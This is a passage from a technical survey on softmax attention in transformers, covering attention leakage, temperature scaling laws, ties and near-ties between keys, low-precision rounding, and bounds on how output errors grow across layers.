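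The formula ln N + σ²/2 holds only when σ is below √(2 ln N). The average of exp(score) comes mostly from scores near σ², and the number of competitors that high is, very roughly, N·exp(−σ²/2). If σ exceeds √(2 ln N), a typical sample contains none of them, so the average overstates the typical sum. A few of the strongest competitors then supply most of S, and the required margin is about σ√(2 ln N). *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) covers both cases, which it takes from the random energy model, a standard model in statistical physics. Below the crossover, ln N + σ²/2 exceeds σ√(2 ln N) by (√(2 ln N) − σ)²/2.

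| σ, with N = 10,000 | Margin from the strongest competitor | Margin from the whole sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| 6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |

The strongest competitor gives a good estimate of the total leaked attention only when the scores are widely spread. The figures here are leading-order approximations. For example, the leading-order estimate for the highest of 10,000 standard normal draws is 4.3, but the actual average is about 3.85.

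Scores in trained models aren't quite normal or independent. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences, added up the attention each filler sentence received in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, and standardised the logarithms of these totals. In Llama, the highest value averaged 93% to 97% of the predicted √(2 ln N). In Gemma, it was close to the prediction at 20 and 100 sentences but about 50% above it at 50. Both models had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and at 100 sentences the values were clearly not independent. Heavier upper tails make S larger than N·exp(σ²/2), so the Gaussian formula can underestimate a leak. The experiment measured attention to whole sentences, so it doesn't directly test either formula for individual keys.

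Gemma nevertheless found the code every time, even among 400 filler sentences. Accuracy dropped only when some filler sentences matched the true one except for the number, falling to 67% with one such decoy, 33% with two and 7% with five. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that the number of confusable competitors predicts failure better than the total number. That agrees with the mathematics, since close competitors raise N(t) where exp(−t) is still large. But with these decoys, nothing in the prompt identifies the right code. Guessing would give 50%, 33% and 17%. The results are not far from that, given only 15 trials each, so the drop may have little to do with leakage.

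### Competitors that move together

Repeated passages and near-duplicate records produce groups of keys whose scores rise and fall together. Park models each competitor's score as the sum of two Gaussian parts, one shared by its whole group and one of its own, with correlation ρ between scores in the same group.

Repetition has two opposite effects on the competitors' total. For a fixed number of keys and a fixed σ, a higher correlation lowers the expected logarithm of the total, because correlated scores provide fewer independent chances of a very high score. But adding copies raises the total, because each copy adds a term.

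Correlation lowers the required margin only slightly at ordinary sizes. For 100 groups of 100 competitors with ρ = 0.8, correlation has no leading-order effect while σ is below about 3.4, according to Park's formulas, so the required margin for σ = 1 remains 9.7. At σ = 6, correlation lowers the margin from 25.8 to 24.5.

Dividing each group's weight by its size offsets duplicates, but not the occasional very high score within a group. Park proves that with M groups the target then needs a margin of at least σ√(2 ln M), even if β is chosen after seeing all the scores. Averaging the scores in each group before softmax lowers this to σ√(2ρ ln M). In the example, with σ = 1 and the best choice of β, the required margins are 4.1 without correction, 3.0 with division and 2.7 with averaging. These results assume that the groups are known and that the target is alone in its group. If a relevant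 group has several matching items, averaging can discard useful evidence.

### Why the published sharpening laws disagree

If the scores don't spread out enough as a text gets longer, a larger β can compensate. Published theories and methods give different rates at which β should grow with the number of keys n, including √log n, log n and (log n)². Hayase and Karakida resolve this disagreement by showing that β has to grow at the same rate as Λ, which depends on the shape of N(t).

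| Where the competitors lie | Shape of N(t) | Growth of Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, with the highest draw as the winner | about exp(t√(2 ln n)) near the top | √log n |
| All at one fixed gap | jumps from 1 to n at that gap | log n |
| All at one gap that shrinks like 1/log n | the same jump, ever closer to the top | (log n)² |
| Random keys around a query in d dimensions | about n·t^((d−1)/2) near the query | n^(2/(d−1)) |

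The first row differs from the calculation with a target of score m because its winner is the highest of the random scores. As n grows, the gaps between neighbouring top scores shrink like 1/√(2 ln n), according to a short derivation in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Multiplying the scores by a factor of order √log n keeps those gaps from shrinking to zero.

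Their main result concerns the fixed gap in the second row. In their model every token's vector has the same cosine similarity ρ to every other token's, and queries, keys and values are all copies of the normalised token vectors. Each token is then its own winner, at a gap of β(1 − ρ) above all the rest. If β = γ ln n, the equal-gap formula gives a leak of very nearly

ε = 1/(1 + n^(γ(1−ρ) − 1))

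As n goes to infinity, this tends to 1 when γ is below the threshold 1/(1 − ρ), to 1/2 at the threshold, and to 0 above it.

Chen and colleagues call this a phase transition because of how the outputs change across the threshold. Below the threshold, one attention layer without residual connections turns all tokens to the same direction. Above it, the layer leaves every token unchanged. The leak is zero there, but this isn't useful because the head passes on nothing from other tokens. At the threshold, the tokens move partway toward each other, for instance from a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.8.

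At practical lengths the transition is gradual. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2. For 1,024 keys, raising γ from 1.8 to 2.2 lowers the leak from 67% to 33%. Even with about a million keys, the same change lowers it only from 80% to 20%.

Competitors at two different gaps can produce an intermediate phase, in which a small group of close keys takes most of the attention. Suppose 100 of 10,000 keys have similarity 0.8 to the query token, the rest have similarity 0, and γ is 1.5. The token's own key contributes 10⁶ to the denominator, the 100 close keys contribute 6.3 × 10⁶, and all the others contribute 10⁴. The leak is 86%, and nearly all of it goes to the 100 close keys. The token's own key contributes more than the group only when γ exceeds 2.5. Λ gives the same threshold, since it is the larger of ln(101)/0.2 = 23.1 and ln(10,000)/1 = 9.2, and 23.1 is 2.5 times ln n.

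The (log n)² law comes from YaRN, a method for extending a model to longer texts. YaRN multiplies both queries and keys by a factor that grows with log n, so the scores grow with the square of that factor. Chen and colleagues present their result as justifying YaRN and other methods, although they list YaRN's growth as (log n)². In their model, growth at that rate would eventually put all of each token's attention on itself. That rate would be right only if the gaps shrank as in the third row.

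The power of n in the last row is a more recent addition. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, study a fixed query and n random keys on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Softmax gives comparable weight to keys whose gaps differ by no more than about 1/β. The expected number of keys that close to the query is of order n·β^(−(d−1)/2), which stays constant if β grows like n^(2/(d−1)). If β grows faster, the nearest key receives all the weight in the limit, and if it grows more slowly, every individual weight tends to zero. At the critical rate, a few of the nearest keys share most of the attention, and their shares remain random at any context length.

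In high dimensions, the power law n^(2/(d−1)) grows more slowly than log n over realistic context lengths. For d = 65, going from 1,024 to 131,072 keys multiplies the power law by only 1.16, compared with 1.70 for log n. The theorem also holds d fixed while n goes to infinity, and its limit may reveal little about contexts of ordinary length, which have no keys near the query when keys are spread evenly in 65 dimensions. If the keys lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, as learned keys might, the smaller dimension replaces d. Bruno and colleagues also attribute the competing laws to different score geometries, not to a disagreement between models.

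### Measured exponents

Hayase and Karakida tested whether β should grow like log n by fitting a power, (log n)^ξ, in two experiments.

In the first experiment, Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on windows of 8,192 tokens, was run on longer windows of books and scientific papers. At lengths n beyond 8,192, the scores were multiplied by (ln n/ln 8,192)^ξ, and perplexity was lowest with ξ between 2 and 2.5. In the second, GPT-124M, a small GPT-2-style model, was trained with a separate learned multiplier for each position up to 1,024. From position 64 onwards, a ξ of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted the learned multipliers best.

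They then used only the attention scores to estimate how fast Λ grew. In Qwen, its exponent was about 2.3 for windows of 16,384 tokens and 1.75 for windows of 32,768, while the exponents that gave the best perplexity were 2.5 and 2.0. In GPT-124M, it was between 0.52 and 0.69, slightly above the exponents of the learned multipliers. In both models, the growth of Λ correctly indicated whether β should grow faster or more slowly than log n.

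This is good evidence against a universal log n law, but the exponents are uncertain. Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, ln n grows by only 15%, so exponents of 1, 2 and 2.5 correspond to multipliers of 1.15, 1.33 and 1.43. Many other curves would pass through the same points. In GPT-124M, the fitted exponent also depends on where the fit starts. For one of the two training datasets, moving the start from position 10 to position 200 raises the exponent from 0.38 to 0.62. Each configuration had a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

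The Qwen trends can't continue indefinitely either, because the number of keys within the gap that determines Λ fell as the text grew, and it can't fall below two. The exponent also changed when the window doubled, so it isn't a constant of the model.

Perplexity is also an indirect test of selection. The experiment applied one multiplier to every head, including heads that may work best with their attention spread out, so the best value is a compromise among them. A head that has to select one token may need a different multiplier, which can be found from that head's N(t). The theory doesn't predict a head's scores from the architecture or the training data, so someone has to measure them at the sequence length in question.

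## Ties, near-ties and repeated maxima

An exact tie for the top score makes Λ infinite, and 7% to 9% of the Qwen rows had one. But a tie isn't an error if the tied keys carry the same value, because the head passes on that value however it divides the weight among them.

### Several keys at the top score

Suppose that k keys share the top score and m other keys all have a gap of Δ. In the softmax denominator, each of the k winners contributes exp(0) = 1 and each of the others contributes exp(−Δ). The winners therefore hold

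k / (k + m·exp(−Δ))

of the attention together, and each winner gets an equal share, 1/(k + m·exp(−Δ)).

If the gaps differ, B, the sum of exp(−gap) over the keys below the maximum, replaces m·exp(−Δ), and the leak is

ε = B/(k + B)

The earlier formula for leaked attention, S/(1 + S), is wrong when k keys tie for the maximum. S then includes the other k − 1 winners, each at a gap of zero, so the formula counts their weight as leaked. Each winner's weight is still 1/(1 + S).

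Repeating the maximum lowers the leak. In the sequence 3, 7, 6 the leak was 27.9% and the output 6.68. Adding a second 7 leaves B at 0.3862 but raises k, the number of copies of the maximum, to 2, so the leak falls to 16.2% and the output rises to 6.82. Having k copies reduces the leak exactly as much as adding ln k to every gap. The table shows the effect for 1,024 keys when every key below the maximum has a gap of 5.

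| Copies of the maximum | Leak | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 40.6% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 0.9% |

If the copies make up a fixed fraction of the text, the leak stops growing with length. With 10% of the keys at the maximum and the rest at a gap of 5, it is 5.7% at any length. This doesn't contradict the dispersion theorem, which makes every individual weight shrink towards zero but leaves the winners' combined weight free to stay large. (Copies of the runner-up have the opposite effect, since each adds a term to B.)

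The tied keys of a max-finding head are copies of the same number and usually have the same value vector. In a head that looks up a record by name, tied keys may have different values. If two records for the same name hold the values 2 and 9, their keys tie and the head outputs the average, 5.5, which is in neither record. Leaked mass doesn't measure this error. If there are no other keys, it is zero, because all the weight is on keys with the top score.

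### When the top two scores are close

If two keys differ in score by δ and no other key matters, the higher one gets

1 / (1 + exp(−βδ))

of the attention and the lower one gets the rest. At β = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives a split of 52/48 and a difference of 1 gives 73/27. A 99/1 split needs βδ to reach ln 99, about 4.6, so a difference of 0.1 requires a β of 46.

The leaked mass drops abruptly when a near-tie becomes exact. At δ = 0.1, the lower-scoring key receives 47.5% of the attention, all of which counts as leaked. At δ = 0, the same key receives 50% and none of it counts as leaked, although the head's output has hardly changed. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore have very different values of ε, so a table of leaks is easier to interpret if it lists near-ties separately.

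Other keys do matter in practice, and a lemma from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, gives a condition for ignoring them. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the three highest of n scores, with x₁ − x₂ = δ, which may be zero. If

β ≥ ln((n − 2)/ε) / (x₁ − x₃)

then every weight is within ε of the two-key split, where ε is the chosen tolerance. The reason is that the ratio between the top two weights depends only on βδ. The other keys take weight from both in proportion, and together they hold at most (n − 2)·exp(−β(x₁ − x₃)), which the condition keeps at or below ε.

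The difference δ doesn't appear in this condition. With 1,024 keys, a third score 5 below the top and a tolerance of 1%, a β of 2.31 is enough, whether the top two scores are equal or differ by 0.1. If they differ by 0.1, the top two keys split their weight 56/44 at that β. The same lemma covers selecting the top key alone, with x₁ − x₂ in place of x₁ − x₃ and n − 1 in place of n − 2. For a difference of 0.1, this requires a β of about 115. Most of that β is needed only to separate the top two keys, which may be unnecessary.

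In Hu and colleagues' construction, a near-tie can be harmless or harmful, depending on which output coordinates the tied points write to. Their head approximates a number by selecting the closest of several evenly spaced points, so the top two scores nearly tie when the number lies close to midway between two points. If both points write to the same coordinate, the head mixes two neighbouring numbers, which still gives a good approximation. If they write to different coordinates, the mixture spreads the answer over both, and for that case the theorem excludes a small region of inputs around the ties.

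Excluding a small region is reasonable for continuous inputs, where exact ties are rare, but less so for tokens from a finite vocabulary. For example, a list of ten integers drawn at random from 1 to 100 has a tied maximum about 5% of the time.

### Leftmost, rightmost and average

The three variants of hard attention give the same output unless keys with different values tie for the highest score. For example, if four keys have scores 7, 3, 7, 6 and values 2, 5, 9, 4, the first and third keys tie at 7 but have values 2 and 9.

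| Rule | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Rightmost | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 9 |
| Average | ½, 0, ½, 0 | 5.5 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.419, 0.008, 0.419, 0.154 | 5.26 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.498, 0.000, 0.498, 0.003 | 5.49 |

As β grows, softmax approaches average-hard attention. Keys tied for the maximum score have equal exponentials at every β, so raising β shifts weight to them from lower-scoring keys but keeps their weights equal.

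How hard attention handles ties matters when someone uses a proof about it to draw conclusions about softmax. Leftmost and rightmost attention are called unique-hard attention because one key gets all the weight. Transformers that use it, with no position information except masking, recognise exactly the star-free regular languages. These don't include the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. Average-hard attention can do more because ties let it compute proportions. If every key has the same score and the value is 1 for some tokens and 0 for the rest, the output is the fraction of tokens with value 1.

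Yang and colleagues point out that nobody had previously shown that softmax transformers can simulate unique-hard attention in general, even though one might expect softmax to be at least as capable as this weaker kind of attention. Ties are the difficulty, because softmax averages over the tied positions while unique-hard attention selects one of them.

Exact ties are also fragile in deeper layers, because errors from earlier layers can move two tied scores apart. If the scores differ by e, the higher-scoring key gets 1/(1 + exp(−βe)) of the pair's combined weight, so the split stays close to even only while e is much smaller than 1/β. At β = 100, an error of 0.01 turns 50/50 into 73/27. A larger β reduces the leak in each layer but makes the layer's ties more sensitive to input errors, and a bound for a whole network must account for this.

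### Breaking a tie by position

To make softmax choose one of several tied keys, Yang and colleagues add a small term that depends on a key's position, then multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the length. They assume that every key below the maximum is at least 1 below it. With n keys at positions j = 1 to n, the new scores are

- 2γn·(s_j + j/(2n)) to select the rightmost winner,
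- 2γn·(s_j − j/(2n)) to select the leftmost winner,
- γn²·(s_j − 1/j) to select the rightmost winner when the position codes can't depend on the final length.

Here γ ≥ 1 sets the sharpness. In each case the output differs from the hard rule's output by at most 4·exp(−γ) times the largest value in absolute terms. For values between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.20 at γ = 3, small enough for a feedforward layer to round the result correctly to 0 or 1.

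The position term must be small enough not to overturn a real difference in score. The term j/(2n) varies by less than ½ over the whole sequence, so it can't lift a key past one that scores 1 more. But it separates neighbouring keys by only 1/(2n). For 1,000 keys this gap is 0.0005, and without further scaling, softmax would split attention between two tied neighbours 50.01/49.99. Multiplying by 2γn widens the gap to γ, and at γ = 3 the split becomes 95/5.

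Any other small position term would also need a factor of order n. The term must give n positions n different values in order while varying by less than 1 in total, so some pair of neighbours differs by less than 1/(n − 1). Separating that pair by γ requires a factor greater than γ(n − 1).

Yang and colleagues give a more general reason, based on the 1/n limit from *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Changing one symbol can flip a rightmost rule's output from 0 to 1, but the limit rules out such a large change for long inputs. Something in the network must therefore grow by a factor of n, so they don't expect a construction with a factor of smaller order.

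The n² in the last formula comes from the choice of 1/j. A left-to-right model encodes position j before the final length n is available, so it can't use j/n. The term −1/j depends only on the key's position and never varies by more than 1, but two neighbours near position n differ by only about 1/n². In such a model, the factor uses the number of visible keys in place of n. A term that levels off more slowly, such as a small multiple of −1/ln(j + 1), would need a smaller factor, about n·(ln n)², but 1/j is easy for a softmax head to compute.

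After scaling, the scores fall by at least γ for every position further from the selected key, in a stepped pattern that Yang and colleagues call a ziggurat. The other keys then contribute at most exp(−γ) + exp(−2γ) + … on each side. This sum stays bounded however many keys there are, so the guarantee has no ln n term. If all 1,000 keys tie and γ is 3, the rightmost one gets 95.0% of the attention, only slightly less than with a single tied neighbour. *Exposing Attention Glitches* uses a slightly larger scaling factor, T·log T.

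Yang and colleagues use this method to attend to the previous token with two heads. The first gives all even positions one score and all odd positions a score 1 lower, so every visible even position ties for the maximum. Breaking the tie to the right selects the last even position, which is the previous token if the current position is odd. The second head does the same for odd positions, and a feedforward layer uses the output of whichever head fits the current position. Each head depends on tie-breaking, so without the factor of n it would output something close to an average over half the text.

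### Copying every key leaves the output unchanged

If every key and its value appear r times with the same scores, the sum of weighted values and the softmax denominator both increase by a factor of r, so the output stays the same. Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, call this repetition invariance and present it as a thought experiment. The sequences 3, 7, 6 and 3, 7, 6, 3, 7, 6 both give 6.68, although the second contains the maximum twice.

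A head's output therefore doesn't indicate how many times the maximum occurs. Duplicating only the maximum raises the output from 6.68 to 6.82 in the earlier example, but only because the leak shrinks. A wider score gap would also raise the output, and the effect of duplication disappears as β grows. Uniform attention can give the proportion of tokens that hold the maximum, but not their number, since 2 out of 6 and 20 out of 60 are the same proportion.

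The invariance breaks if even one key isn't copied exactly, and Yang and colleagues use this to count tokens that meet some condition. One head attends evenly to the i visible positions, with the value 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, so it outputs 1/i. A second head outputs the proportion of tokens that meet the condition, and a third uses the two numbers to look up the count. Position encodings also break the invariance in trained models, since they can give copies at different positions different scores.

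Yu and Ha divide the exponentials by the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers, rather than by their sum, with p slightly above 1. With this normalisation, r copies make the output r^(1 − 1/p) times as long as one copy would. They chose p = 1.1 for models that predict future links in a changing network, and at that value ten copies lengthen the output by 23%. Prediction improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

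However, leaked weight also lengthens the output, so the output's length does not reliably show how many keys tie for the maximum. At p = 2, two tied keys with no leak multiply the length by 1.41, while the leak in the sequence 3, 7, 6, which has a single maximum, multiplies it by 1.30. Yu and Ha also found that a later normalisation layer, which rescales vectors to a standard size, can erase these differences in length.

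### Ties from low-precision numbers

Rounding can also create ties by turning two slightly different scores into the same number. One common 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) has three fraction bits, so its values between 8 and 16 are 1 apart. If a system stored scores in this format, 10.6 and 11.4 would both become 11, and a 69/31 split of attention between the two keys would become 50/50.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two language models, describes ties between attention weights, which are the outputs of softmax. It calls these weights the "attention score" and states that 60 to 120 keys share each level. The system rounds the weights to FP8 just before multiplying them by the values. This step doesn't round the scores that go into softmax, so the ties don't change which key has the highest score or how softmax calculates the leak.

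The measurement covered each head on 12 contexts of 10,532 to 63,641 tokens from a customer-service benchmark. Between 4,730 and 7,981 keys had weights in the range that the format could represent, and those weights occupied only 35 to 80 distinct levels. The average was 60 to 120 keys per level, but the keys were spread very unevenly, and the highest level had only one to three. After rounding, the total weight was between 99.4% and 100.1% of the original.

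The format's spacing explains why the largest weight stays distinct after rounding unless another weight is close to it. Over most of its range, the format has eight levels for each doubling, so neighbouring levels differ by 7% to 13%. Two weights that round to the same level usually come from scores within about 0.12 of each other. Softmax would have split the attention between two such keys about 53/47 at most, and rounding makes it 50/50, which erases the order of keys whose weights were already nearly equal.

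NVIDIA argues that this crowding reduces accuracy only when the keys on a level are easy to confuse. Its evidence comes from MRCR-128k, a test in which the model must find one of several near-identical items by its position in the text. Quantised versions of the larger model, which store many numbers at lower precision, scored 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points below the reference on this test but showed no clear loss on three other long-context tests. The relative loss was largest with four candidates, at 8.3%, compared with 5.1% for two and 4.0% for eight. NVIDIA's explanation is that margins are wide with two candidates, and that with eight the unquantised model already fails most of the time, so it has little accuracy to lose.

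That pattern fits the argument but doesn't isolate rounded attention weights as the cause. All the quantised versions also used 4-bit numbers in other layers, and the loss was 2.8 points even when the matrices that compute queries, keys and values kept 16 bits. In the smaller model, storing keys and values in 16 bits instead of 8 recovered 1.4 points with everything else fixed. That comparison is more direct evidence that the attention layers' precision matters, but it changes the precision of the keys and values themselves. NVIDIA also counted the crowded levels on the customer-service texts, not on the test where accuracy fell.

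### What trained models do with repeated keys

Softmax divides weight equally only if the scores are equal, and trained models may give repeated tokens unequal scores. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, tested this with small two-layer softmax transformers that had learned to read a list of token pairs and then, when shown the first token of a pair again, predict its partner. In training, each first token had only one partner. In the test, each of 64 first tokens appeared in four pairs with different partners, in random order.

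Averaged over three training runs, the models gave a probability of 52.8% to the latest partner, 3.7% to the second and 0.5% to the first, compared with 25% each under an even split. Tokens other than the four partners got 25.8% in total, which leaves 17.2% for the third partner. A model with Brösamle's attention rule, which reads only the latest exact match, gave 99.6% to the latest partner.

The softmax models therefore favoured recent pairs, although their training never required a choice between competing partners. One likely reason is that their rotary position codes make scores depend on distance, which turns would-be ties into near-ties. Another model might not favour recent pairs, or might favour them less strongly.

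The percentages are next-token probabilities, not attention weights. The model computes them with another softmax after the attention layers, which can exaggerate a modest difference in attention. The test sequences had 256 pairs, while these models had trained on at most 64, so some of the 25.8% on other tokens may come from the greater length. Recording the attention weights on the four partners would show how the heads divide their attention.

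### Telling a harmless tie from a harmful one

The following steps apply to one head and one query.

1. List the keys whose scores are within 4.6/β of the top score. Each of them gets more than 1% of the winner's weight. Use the precision at which the model will run, since rounding can create ties that a 32-bit calculation doesn't show.
2. Compare their value vectors, after the matrix that writes the head's output back into the network. If they differ by less than the next layer can tolerate, the tie is harmless for the output. For an exact tie, calculate the leak with B/(k + B). In a near-tie, treat the weight on the close runners-up as correctly placed, even though it counts towards ε.
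3. If the values differ, calculate the weighted average that the head will output and apply the rule for a correct answer to it. An average is fine if the task asks for a proportion or a mean. It is an error if the task asks for one particular record.
4. If the task needs the first or the latest of the tied keys, measure the score difference that position creates between them, at the longest text the head will have to handle. For two keys, βδ has to reach 4.6 for a 99/1 split. If many keys tie, add up exp(−βδ) over all of them.
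5. Check whether a later layer needs to know how many keys tied. If it does, even a tie between identical values loses something the network needs, unless another head supplies the count.

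## From leaked weight to error in the head's output

Later layers receive the head's output, not its attention weights, so the error from a leak depends on the values of the keys that receive the leaked weight. A 20% leak can leave the output unchanged, while a 1% leak can cause a large error if one of those values is very large.

### An exact formula for the error

Suppose there is a unique winner with value v*. It has a weight of 1 − ε, and its competitors share the remaining ε. Let μ be the average of the competitors' values, each weighted by its part of the leaked mass. The head output o is then (1 − ε)·v* + ε·μ, and subtracting v* leaves

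o − v* = ε·(μ − v*)

In the sequence 3, 7, 6, nearly all of the leaked weight goes to the 6, so μ is 5.86. The error is 0.2786 × (5.86 − 7) = −0.32, so the head outputs 6.68 instead of 7.

Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, prove this for a method that speeds up attention by keeping only the k highest-scoring keys. The error is the dropped weight times the difference between the average dropped value and the average kept value. Hard attention with a unique winner is the case k = 1. A larger k is useful for near-ties, because the close runners-up are then kept and the error comes only from dropping the remaining keys.

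The formula still holds after any linear map, such as the matrix that writes the head's output back into the network. An analyst comparing two answers can project the values onto the direction that separates those answers and ignore the rest of the error.

Without the full list of values, a bound has to do. The table gives three for the sequence 3, 7, 6.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact size of the error | 0.32 |
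| √(ε/(1 − ε)) × standard deviation of the values | 0.38 |
| ε × largest distance from the winner's value | 1.11 |
| 2ε × largest absolute value | 3.90 |

The last bound comes from comparing the softmax weights with those of hard attention. Softmax gives the maximal key ε less weight and the other keys together ε more, so the absolute differences add up to 2ε. The total variation distance is half that sum, so it equals the leaked mass. If no value vector is longer than C, the head's output differs from that of hard attention by at most 2Cε.

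This bound doesn't account for the balance between losses and gains, so adding 1,000 to all three values would raise it to 561 but leave the error at 0.32. The bound from distances avoids this problem. An average of the competitors' values can't be further from v* than the furthest of those values, so the error is at most ε times the distance from v* to that furthest value.

The standard deviation in the remaining bound is weighted by the attention weights. The bound equals the error when all the losing values are equal, and it is close to the error here because most of the leaked mass is on the 6.

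### Three errors from the same leak

Let the winner have the value 7 and a weight of 0.8, and let four competitors have a weight of 0.05 each.

| Losing values | μ | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 3, 10, 5, 8 | 6.5 | 6.9 | −0.1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 6.2 | −0.8 |

The leak is 20% in each row. The largest distance is 4 in both the second and third rows, so the distance bound is 0.8 for both, but only the third row's error reaches it. In the second row, the losing values lie on both sides of the winner's value, so their errors mostly cancel. In the third, all the losing values shift the output in the same direction.

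When a max-finding head ranks the tokens correctly, the errors from leaked weight don't cancel, because every other token's value is below the maximum and so pulls the output down. For a head that copies tokens, the worst case is when all the competitors carry the same wrong token, which gets more weight than the right one once ε exceeds one half.

When the values are vectors, cancellation usually makes the head's output too short but leaves its direction about right. The average of a thousand vectors of length 1 in independent random directions is only about 0.03 long. If the competitors' values scatter like this, μ is close to zero instead of close to v*, and the output is roughly (1 − ε)·v*. This is harmless if the next step uses only the output's direction, but harmful if it compares the output with a fixed threshold.

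### Output bounds from the smallest gap

If every competitor has a gap of at least γ, S is at most (n − 1)·exp(−γ). The leak is smaller than S, so the total weight difference from hard attention, 2ε, is below

2n·exp(−γ)

Multiplying this bound by the length of the longest value vector gives a bound on the output error. The bound on the weights goes back to *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021), which allows s kept keys that all score at least γ above the rest. The bound there is 2(n − s)/(s·exp(γ)), so it is about ten times smaller with ten keys tied for the top score than with one.

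The total weight difference cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative until γ exceeds ln n. With 1,024 keys, the bound is 13.8 at a gap of 5 and 0.093 at a gap of 10. It is nearly tight at a gap of 10, because the difference would be 0.089 if all competitors were at that gap.

The factor n disappears if the scores fall by at least γ with every step away from the winner, as they do after the tie-breaking of Yang and colleagues. With keys on both sides of the winner and x written for exp(−γ),

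S ≤ 2(x + x² + x³ + …) = 2x/(1 − x)

and therefore 2ε = 2S/(1 + S) ≤ 4x/(1 + x), which is less than 4·exp(−γ). Multiplied by the largest absolute value, this is their tie-breaking bound on the output error.

The bound for steadily falling scores doesn't depend on length, because each extra key is further from the winner and contributes less than the one before. At γ = 3, the tenth key on one side adds less than 10⁻¹³ to S. If all the competitors were at a gap of 3, each extra key would add the same 0.05. The general bound is useless at that gap from 21 keys onwards, while the bound for steadily falling scores stays below 0.2 at any length. But the scores must cover a much wider range, which grows with the length of the text. With 1,000 keys and the winner at one end, the furthest key has to score about 3,000 below it.

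The error need not grow with sequence length, even when the values grow with position. To look up the number t, Yang and colleagues give position j the value j and a score gap of γ(j − t)². A key k positions from t has a value that is off by k, but it gets at most exp(−γk²) times the maximal key's weight. The product of the two shrinks so quickly with k that the total error is at most 1.5·exp(−γ) for γ ≥ 1, or 0.075 at γ = 3. Multiplying the leaked weight by the largest value would give an error estimate that grows with n.

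### How errors grow from layer to layer

In a deeper network, each head also receives vectors that already contain small errors. As β goes to infinity, the output of a softmax network still approaches that of the same network with average-hard attention, because every step is continuous. Yang and colleagues point out that this argument gives no rate of convergence, and they derive one.

They start with the scores. If each score is wrong by at most e, the weights differ from average-hard attention on the correct scores by a total of at most

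2n·exp(−βγ) + 4βe

The first term, the leak, shrinks as β grows, while the second, the effect of the wrong scores, grows with β. For 1,000 keys, γ = 1 and e = 0.001, the bound reaches its minimum of 0.057 at a β of about 13 and rises to 0.080 at β = 20.

The second term is needed because of ties. When a key has weight a, a small change in its own score changes that weight by βa(1 − a) times as much, which is largest at a = ½. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of 1/(4T) on the norm of the whole matrix of sensitivities, where T = 1/β is the temperature, but that is the limit for one weight's response to its own score. When two keys split the weight evenly, the norm is 1/(2T), because one weight rises as the other falls.

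Score errors matter much less when a single key has the highest score. Errors of at most e shrink its gap γ by at most 2e, so the weight difference stays below 2n·exp(−β(γ − 2e)). In the example, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 20, compared with 0.080 from the bound that allows ties. Increasing β always lowers this bound if 2e is less than γ.

Lemma 25 of Yang and colleagues extends the calculation to a whole layer. Let η be the largest error in the vectors entering the layer, and let X be the largest entry in the network's input vectors, or 1 if that is greater. For small enough η, the error leaving the layer is at most

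K·X·(n·exp(−βγ) + β·X·η)

The constant K doesn't depend on n. The proof follows the error through the layer.

1. Wrong queries and keys give wrong scores, by at most a constant times X·η.
2. Wrong scores and the leak together give wrong attention weights, as in the previous bound.
3. The head applies these weights to values that are themselves slightly wrong, and the residual connection adds the old error again.
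4. The feedforward layer can multiply the error by a constant but adds none of its own.

Each layer therefore adds a new error a = K·X·n·exp(−βγ) and multiplies the old one by r = K·X²·β. After L layers the total is at most a(1 + r + … + r^(L−1)). (One line of the published proof lacks the minus sign in the exponent of a; the next line has it.)

With n = 1,000, γ = 1, X = 1, K = 10 and β = 13.8, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 1.4 after two and more than 26,000 after four. Keeping it at 0.01 after more than one layer requires a larger β.

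| Layers | β needed for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 58.4 |

The error bound grows exponentially with depth, but the required β grows far more slowly, because raising β shrinks the leak exponentially. Theorem 26 states the general result. For any target error that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n, it is enough for β to grow like

(1/γ)·ln(n·X/γ)

If the smallest gap shrinks like 1/n^k, as in many theoretical constructions, and X grows no faster than a power of n, this is of order n^k·ln n. For a fixed gap, it is only of order ln n.

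These rates are of little use for estimating the error in a particular network, because K is enormous. Each layer can also enlarge the vectors, and the proof allows for a factor of at least 2(d² + 1)(d + 1) per layer, where d is the width. At a width of 64, that is about 530,000. K therefore grows exponentially with depth too, and Yang and colleagues warn that their theorem has such a hidden dependence. Running a trained network with both kinds of attention and comparing the outputs is far more informative.

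### Rounding by a feedforward layer

Errors don't have to accumulate if the correct output can only be 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues use a feedforward layer to compute

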